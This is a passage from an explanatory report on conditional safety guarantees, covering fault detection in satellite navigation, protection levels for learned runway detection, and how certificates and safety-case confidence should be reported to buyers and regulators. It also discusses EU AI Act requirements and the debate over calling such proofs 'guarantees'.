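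The simulated example shows how a fitted tail can fail, because the true error distribution is known. One error in ten comes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 m. The fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of only 8.72 m, so its tail is too light to bound the errors beyond about 37 m. Under the fitted Gaussian, one in a billion individual distance errors would exceed 53 m, but about ten in a billion actually do.

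The discrepancy is only a factor of ten because the true tail is also Gaussian. If a few errors had a different cause, such as a sudden jump in a satellite clock, the past data might contain no sign of them, and extreme value theory could not reveal them.

In aviation, the fitted distribution covers only normal, fault-free errors. According to *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation*, overbounding provides models of these errors that are valid 99.999% of the time. Engineers treat the remaining cases as faults, which may be of any size. They assume a probability for each fault and use redundant measurements to detect it.

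### Detecting faults of any size

Suppose the braking car had four sensors for the same distance and averaged their readings. If one reads 2 m too long, the average moves by 0.5 m. The faulty reading is then 1.5 m above the average, and each of the others is 0.5 m below it. These differences are called residuals, and their combined length is √(1.5² + 3 × 0.5²) = 1.73 m. With no fault and ordinary noise of 0.3 m per sensor, the combined length would typically be about 0.5 m, so a test on the residuals would easily detect this fault, and a larger one even more easily.

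If all four sensors read 2 m too long, their readings agree, so the residuals are zero even though the average is wrong by 2 m.

A satellite receiver applies the same test to its distance measurements in a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so four measurements from one constellation always fit perfectly, and it needs at least a fifth to detect a fault. Yan and colleagues leave out one satellite at a time, predict its measurement from the others, and compare the prediction with the actual value.

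The test can miss a small fault, so the protection level includes an allowance for the largest fault the test is likely to miss. The guarantee now requires a limit on how many measurements are faulty at once and a probability for each combination, rather than a limit on the size of every error. Yan and colleagues assume that a given satellite has a fault in one approach in 100,000, and a whole constellation has one in one approach in 10,000.

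Original RAIM assumed at most one faulty satellite at a time, but a shared cause can produce several faults at once. Yan and colleagues describe a case from 2002, when a wrong ionospheric correction gave several GPS satellites errors of up to 16 m over several days. Newer versions of RAIM also check for multiple simultaneous faults.

### Protection levels for learned runway detection

In August 2026 a team from Stanford and Airbus extended the method to a camera that locates an aircraft relative to a runway. The method of Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, works as follows:

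1. A neural network finds keypoints in the image, such as the four corners of the runway. It gives each a pixel position and a standard deviation.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation for which the known locations of the keypoints would best match those pixels.
3. The residual test measures the mismatch that remains. If it is too large, the system rejects the measurements.
4. If the measurements pass, the system calculates how much error the worst undetected fault could cause and adds an allowance for ordinary noise.

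Each keypoint gives a horizontal and a vertical measurement, so n keypoints give 2n measurements. Position and orientation together have six unknowns, so four corners leave only 8 − 6 = 2 independent checks. If the noise is Gaussian and each mismatch is divided by its standard deviation, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n − 6 degrees of freedom. For four corners and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, the threshold for the length is 4.8.

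#### The worst undetected fault

A fault in one keypoint partly shifts the estimated position and partly increases the residual. The most dangerous fault causes a large shift but a small residual. Bruvik and colleagues measure this with a slope:

g = (error in the estimated position) / (contribution to the residual)

For the averaged range sensors, the slope is 0.5/1.73, or 0.29. With only two sensors it would be 0.71, because each sensor has more influence on the average and there are fewer other sensors to expose a fault. For the runway, the method calculates the slope for each keypoint in its worst fault direction and keeps the largest.

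The next step is to determine the size of the fault. Bruvik and colleagues allow a total integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ and reserve half of it, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for faults. They assume that each keypoint is faulty in one case in 10,000, so the chance that one of the four corners is faulty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The allowed probability of missing a fault is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴), or 1.25%. The smallest fault that the test misses this rarely contributes about 7.0 to the residual, a value called λ.

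The final protection level in direction j is

PL_j = (largest g_j) × λ + k × σ_j

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the estimate due to ordinary noise, and k is the Gaussian multiplier for the other half of the risk. With four corners, k is about 4.6, so the protection level is roughly 7.0g_j + 4.6σ_j.

#### The runway case

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with pixel errors that had a standard deviation of one pixel per coordinate. With only the four corners as keypoints, the protection level along the direction of flight was over 400 m when the camera was 1 km from the runway, and over 700 m at 2 km. When the runway is almost straight ahead, moving the aircraft closer changes the image only slightly, and changing its pitch has a similar effect.

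Increasing the number of keypoints to 30, placed along the runway's edges, reduced the 400 m protection level to less than 26 m. As the number of keypoints n grows, the noise term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) and the fault term as n^(−3/4).

Taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument also helps, because it leaves only three unknowns to estimate from the camera image. At 2 km, this reduced the protection level to under 140 m along the direction of flight, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. The method treats the supplied orientation as exact, so any error in it would need a separate allowance.

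### What the runway method assumes

The method assumes that ordinary pixel errors are Gaussian, with the standard deviation the network outputs. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) calibrates these uncertainties for runway keypoints because a Kalman filter needs them to combine the camera with other sensors. But a standard deviation that fits typical errors may be much too small for the tail.

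Engineers could overbound the pixel errors, as they do satellite errors. The protection level is proportional to the pixel standard deviation, so if keypoints needed an overbound 19 times as wide as their typical scatter, as the satellite GSAT0206 did, a protection level of 26 m would become almost 500 m.

The other option is to count large pixel errors as faults, but then the guarantee depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no analogous calibrated fault model" for neural keypoint predictions, unlike for satellites, which have a history of monitoring. They assume a rate of one in 10,000, as do Tian and colleagues for faults in visual measurements.

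With four corners, the method cannot detect two faults at once, so the probability of a double fault must be subtracted from the permitted risk. If each corner is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, that probability is about 6p². At p = 0.13%, this equals the entire permitted risk of 10⁻⁵, so no protection level is large enough. If pixel errors had the same t-distributed tail as the braking car's sensor, about 0.3% of coordinates would be wrong by more than five standard deviations. Counting those as faults would put p well above 0.13%.

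With 30 keypoints there are 435 possible pairs. If the system checks only for single faults, as it did for the 26 m figure, the limit on p falls to about 0.015%, just above the assumed rate. Checking for pairs as well raises the limit to about 0.14%, but also makes the protection level somewhat larger.

Both calculations assume that keypoints fail independently. Bruvik and colleagues give a misidentified runway edge as an example of a fault, but an edge joins two corners, so misidentifying it could make both wrong. If one fault in 40 affected a second corner, double faults would use up the whole allowed risk of 10⁻⁵. Glare can also hide several keypoints at once, as it did in the earlier landing simulations.

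*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which introduced the residual test for this system, reports that the test weakens as pixel errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the wrong keypoints can fit a wrong aircraft position exactly, so the test cannot detect the fault.

The runway case also permits a risk 100 times as high as the one in ten million that Yan and colleagues use for satellites. At the stricter level, double faults at the assumed rate would account for 60% of the permitted risk with four corners, and the protection level would be about a quarter larger.

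The runway case used simulated Gaussian noise instead of a neural network's output, so it could not test any of these assumptions. Bruvik and colleagues plan to measure fault rates and validate the method on real runway images. By the rule of three, supporting a fault rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent keypoint predictions without a fault, which is feasible. Showing that two corners fail together in fewer than one image in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent images without a joint failure. A set of 300,000 frames from a few landings would contain far fewer independent images.

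## How the validity of a certificate should be reported

The camera-based landing method can give a pilot a protection level of 26 m, but this figure depends on a fault rate that the developers assumed and have not yet measured. A pilot who sees only "26 m" cannot distinguish it from a satellite protection level backed by decades of fault records. Buyers, regulators and insurers have the same problem with other certificates, because they seldom see the proof or the test data and depend on the developer's summary.

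### What the reader needs to know

Suppose the maker of the braking car publishes this summary:

> The emergency braking system is guaranteed safe. Its perception error is below 1.5 m, as 40,000 tests confirm.

Even if the proof is correct and the tests took place, a reader cannot tell from this how likely a collision is.

Calling the car "safe" is too vague. The proof shows only that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It does not cover a driver behind who reacts too late, or a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead, since the car needs 18.75 m to stop.

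The report has to define "perception error" as a quantity that an outsider could measure and find to be too large. For the car, it could be the difference between the estimated distance to the obstacle and the true distance, as measured by a laser scanner. The definition also has to cover obstacles that the detector misses. The certificate also relies on assumptions about braking force and delay, and each needs its own limit.

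The operating conditions determine where the result applies. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as its running example. It starts from a set S of known safe states and requires that braking from any state in S keeps the car in S. That result is useful only to someone who knows which speeds, roads, weather and lighting S includes. Rueß and Burton add that nobody can fully specify the environment of a system that operates in the open, and that the environment can change after the design is complete.

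The reader also needs to know how the engineers chose the test cases. At ten frames a second, the car produces 40,000 frames in 67 minutes, so all the frames in the summary could come from a single sunny drive. The rule of three, which gave a limit of 7.5 exceedances in 100,000 frames for a test of this size with no exceedances, holds only if the frames are independent and the engineers fixed the 1.5 m bound before the tests.

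A rate needs a unit, because someone who mistakes a rate per frame for a rate per journey will greatly underestimate the risk.

The exceedance rate also doesn't measure overshoot, the amount by which an error exceeds the bound. Engineers who have never seen an exceedance have no measurements of overshoot and should report it as unknown.

Random testing does not cover attackers, so the developer also has to name the threat model, even if it is "no attacks".

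Finally, the reader needs to know how anyone would notice an error larger than the bound, what the car would then do, and when the certificate lapses. A software update, a new camera, worn brakes or a change in other people's behaviour can make an assumption false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely. That test result may no longer apply if human drivers get used to such vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

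### A better statement for the braking car

A fuller statement, with hypothetical test conditions and monitoring, could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 of the system stops the car before it reaches a stationary obstacle ahead, if all the assumptions below hold. It brakes fully when the estimated distance falls to 21.75 m. |
| Assumptions | The estimated distance is within 1.5 m of the true distance in every frame. A missed obstacle counts as an exceedance. The brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s². A new estimate arrives every 0.1 seconds, and full braking starts at once. |
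| Operating conditions | Speeds up to 15 m/s on dry, level asphalt in daylight, without fog or rain. |
| Coverage | Engineers fixed the bound, then drew 40,000 independent frames at random from these conditions and found no exceedance. With 95% confidence, exceedances occur in at most 7.5 of every 100,000 frames. |
| Unit | This limit equals 2.7 exceedances an hour, or an exceedance in 0.23% of 30-frame approaches. |
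| Overshoot | Unknown. An overshoot of 10 cm would cause a collision at 1.1 m/s, and one of 1 m a collision at 3.5 m/s. If the system never detects the obstacle, the car hits it at full speed. |
| Threat model | No attacks on the camera, the software or the obstacle's appearance. |
| Noticing an exceedance | The car brakes if camera and radar distances differ by more than 1 m. Nobody has measured how many exceedances this check misses. |
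| Lapse | After 12 months, after any change to the camera, software or brakes, or when test cars with laser scanners record exceedances above the stated limit. |

The braking threshold is 21.75 m instead of the original 20.25 m because the car travels 1.5 m between frames. An engineer who has to write down the timing is likely to notice that this allowance is needed. Any lag in the brakes would require an even higher threshold.

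The tests do not support the words "guaranteed safe", because they do not rule out a rate of 2.7 exceedances an hour. At that rate, 1,000 cars each driving an hour a day would have 2,700 exceedances a day. Most would be harmless, but the proof would not apply to any of them. To support a limit of one exceedance in 1,000 hours, the engineers would need about 108 million independent frames without an exceedance.

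The evidence supports a weaker claim. If the brakes and the timing stay within their limits, we can say with 95% confidence that the car stops in time on at least 99.77% of approaches in the stated conditions.

### Confidence in the claim and in the argument

The 95% in that sentence accounts only for chance in the selection of test frames. The frames may not have been independent, or the stopping-distance equation may omit something that matters on the road. Developers state and answer such doubts in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

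In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework for safety cases, a claim may itself contain a probability, such as 95% confidence that a system is more than 99.9% reliable. Assessors judge separately how far they trust the argument for that claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the forecast. That figure describes the forecasting process, and listeners would still need it if the forecast were "a 70% chance of sun".

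A developer can therefore make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. For the car, 40,000 tests give poor support to the claim that the error never exceeds 1.5 m, but much better support to the weaker claim that it exceeds 1.5 m in at most 7.5 of 100,000 frames. Barrett and colleagues report Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to include any probability one wants to establish in the claim itself and argue for it there.

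Developers in some industries can also justify a probability indirectly, by following a standard that sets how much safety work each level of risk requires. ISO 26262 is such a standard for car electronics. According to Barrett and colleagues, none exists for the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

### Scores that fall as claims are added

Assurance 2.0 also offers ways to calculate a score for the whole argument. Assessors first check that the logic is sound. They then give a probability to each piece of evidence and each supporting assumption, and combine these probabilities in one of two ways:

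product: P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

sum of doubts: P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This claim depended on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five and shutting the system down within one. With supporting assumptions, the argument had seven components, and Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gave 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the other method gave zero.

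To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues consider this extremely difficult for any component, and the seven were only a small part of the full case. The table applies the two formulas to longer arguments in which every component has a confidence of 99%.

| Components | Product | Sum of doubts | Confidence each needs for 95% overall |
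|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 99.75% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 99.95% |

Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume the claims are independent, but only the product requires this. The sum of doubts is a limit that holds whether or not the doubts are related, like the limit for the car's range error, braking force and reaction time. It is often too pessimistic, because several doubts may share a cause.

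The more serious problem for reporting is that disclosing an assumption lowers the score. Suppose two suppliers sell identical braking systems. One lists "the camera cover is clean" as an assumption, with 99% confidence, and the other does not mention it. The first supplier gets the lower score, although the cars are equally safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising the score by hand for more thorough cases, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make scores harder to compare.

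The component probabilities are subjective too. Barrett and colleagues propose having several language models estimate them in a structured procedure modelled on expert panels. This makes the numbers easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

Scores are more useful for comparing doubts within a single case. In the cyberattack example, settling a doubt about whether monitoring would quickly detect attacks raised the score from 17% to 25%, while settling a doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure raised it only to 20%. The developer should therefore probably investigate the monitoring first.

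### Other ways to report confidence

Some assessors count doubts instead of multiplying probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 6|8 means the developer has resolved six of eight recorded doubts. The notation keeps unresolved doubts visible and requires no invented probabilities. But it gives a doubt about glare the same weight as one about a loose cable, and a developer could improve the count by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

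According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that confidence cannot be reduced to one attribute or measurement. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend a diagram that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the agreement among reviewers and the numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, which they expect to prompt questions from the person deciding whether to deploy the system.

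They also recommend a "sentencing statement", another idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which a named evaluator gives a judgement and the reasons for it. The evaluator confirms that they understand the system and have looked for doubts, and identifies evidence that would prove the claim wrong. For the braking car, that could be a laser scanner recording ten exceedances in an hour. The statement contains no score, but it makes the evaluator responsible for the judgement.

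External reviewers can find problems that a developer misses. Barrett and colleagues cite a case in which reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought they found it partly because they had no bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### How people understand these statements

The closest evidence on how people read probabilistic guarantees comes from weather forecasting and medicine. In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time. They misunderstood what the 30% was a percentage of, and readers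 could easily make the same mistake with a coverage of 99% per frame.

Wording also affects how people judge a risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance of harm, citing medical research in which patients were more likely to accept a drug when told it had a 90% chance of no side effects than when told it had a 10% chance of side effects. For the braking car, "the bound holds in at least 99.9925% of frames" and "the bound may fail 2.7 times an hour" describe the same limit, but the second makes the risk much easier to see.

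Many people who approve systems are not specialists. Barrett and colleagues report that British regulators struggle to recruit AI experts, and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States work for the government. They advise developers to define terms such as "unacceptable risk" with numbers, for example as a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum of money.

These findings support using short statements with familiar units, but they do not show whether people understand a condition such as "if the error stays below 1.5 m". A manufacturer could test this by showing drivers both braking statements and asking in which situations they would expect the car to stop.

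### What standards and the EU AI Act require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case but sets no minimum level of performance. Developers have to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. One indicator could be the number of exceedances per hour. Such a count would cover how developers would notice an exceedance and when the certificate lapses, which they easily neglect.

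ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for a safety argument backed by evidence. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them, and neither requires a developer to show its safety case to customers.

The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to give the organizations that use a system instructions covering its purpose, its expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those three properties. The instructions must also cover human oversight, maintenance, expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. Article 15 requires the systems to have an appropriate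 level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used.

These rules cover much of the braking statement, but they do not explicitly require a confidence level, a sampling method or the likely size of errors. A provider could apparently declare "99.99% accuracy" without telling users whether it tested independent frames or one long drive. The Act requires providers to include details of testing in the technical documentation, but they keep this for the authorities and need not give it to users. Technical standards supporting the Act may require more.

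Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission has to take the two articles into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws.

The articles also do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU's governments gave final approval to amendments on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. According to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the amendments postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now August 2028.

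The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while leaving the law's main provisions in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so proposals for longer disclosures are likely to meet resistance. But the braking statement would add little work, since engineers who had tested properly would already have nearly all the information in it.

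### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

Supporters and critics of safety proofs accept that a proof about a physical system depends on assumptions. They disagree about how much such a proof is worth and whether it is fair to call it a "guarantee".

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound relative to the model. For the braking car, the world model contains the stopping-distance equation and the 1.5 m error bound, and the specification requires the car to stop before the obstacle.

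Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time". They also show how to include this in the result. If the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ

They write q as ε, but it is a probability, not an error bound. The formula requires q to limit the risk at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If q is 7.5 in 100,000, the limit from the car's tests, the formula gives 99.77% for an approach of 30 frames but only about 7% for an hour of driving. The car would probably do far better, but the proof and the tests together guarantee no more than this.

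The blog post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* shows how easily such conditions are left out. It proposed combining verified software, measured sensor failure rates and a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The original version stated that if everyone obeyed the rules, cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A reader objected that accidents could also result from a slippery road, a car misreading the road layout or a pedestrian not behaving as the rules assume. The revised version replaced "have accidents" with "cause accidents" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, illegal acts, lightning and meteors.

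Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected more generally in the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A controller can be cautious only if its perception system can estimate its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this problem solved for situations like those in the training data. For new kinds of situation, the system has to represent its inputs in a way that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this. The system also has to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles.

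The post's author agreed in general but replied that the post claimed only that a car can be proved not to cause accidents under stated conditions. Dietterich then suggested calling this "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author added the phrase to the post's title.

Andrew Dickson makes a related criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules on which to base proofs, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications can allow a stated probability of harm.

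*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the point about incomplete knowledge by arguing that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. If the limit holds, a proof that covers every value below 50 applies to the real system. The 1.5 m error bound works the same way. But someone must still show that the real value stays within the range, and measured errors in learned perception have often exceeded their bounds. The post therefore recommends monitors that switch to a backup controller when observations contradict the model.

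When a guarantee is conditional, such monitoring checks the condition, as in the fallback controller for the taxiing aircraft. One critic, in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. The comment shows that even a technically informed reader can take "guarantee" to mean that nothing will go wrong.

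Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a proof with stated assumptions to an informal argument with hidden ones. But stating the assumptions does not make them more likely to be true, and Dietterich doubts that they are true.

Another commenter on the self-driving post defended "guarantee" by comparing it to a shop's guarantee, which promises a certain standard without claiming a proof. The comparison is useful because a shop's guarantee has written terms and an expiry date, and customers know to look for them. But a shop's guarantee also provides a refund or a repair, while a certificate provides no remedy after a crash. "Guaranteed to stop if the distance error is below 1.5 m" is accurate because the condition is in the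 same sentence, whereas "guaranteed safe" is inaccurate even if the conditions appear on another page.

The two sides disagree less about software, where engineers control more of what they need to model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. The British research agency ARIA runs a programme, founded by Dalrymple, on mathematical safety guarantees. In November 2025 the programme widened its focus from controlling physical systems to a general set of verification tools, and it has since made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives faster AI progress as the reason, not any difficulty with the physical world.

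Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, that as AI systems take over producing proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. Ammann adds that anyone who receives a proof from another organization needs good reason to believe that it describes the system they are using. A buyer of the braking car would have to check that it runs version 4.2 of the software, the version on the certificate.
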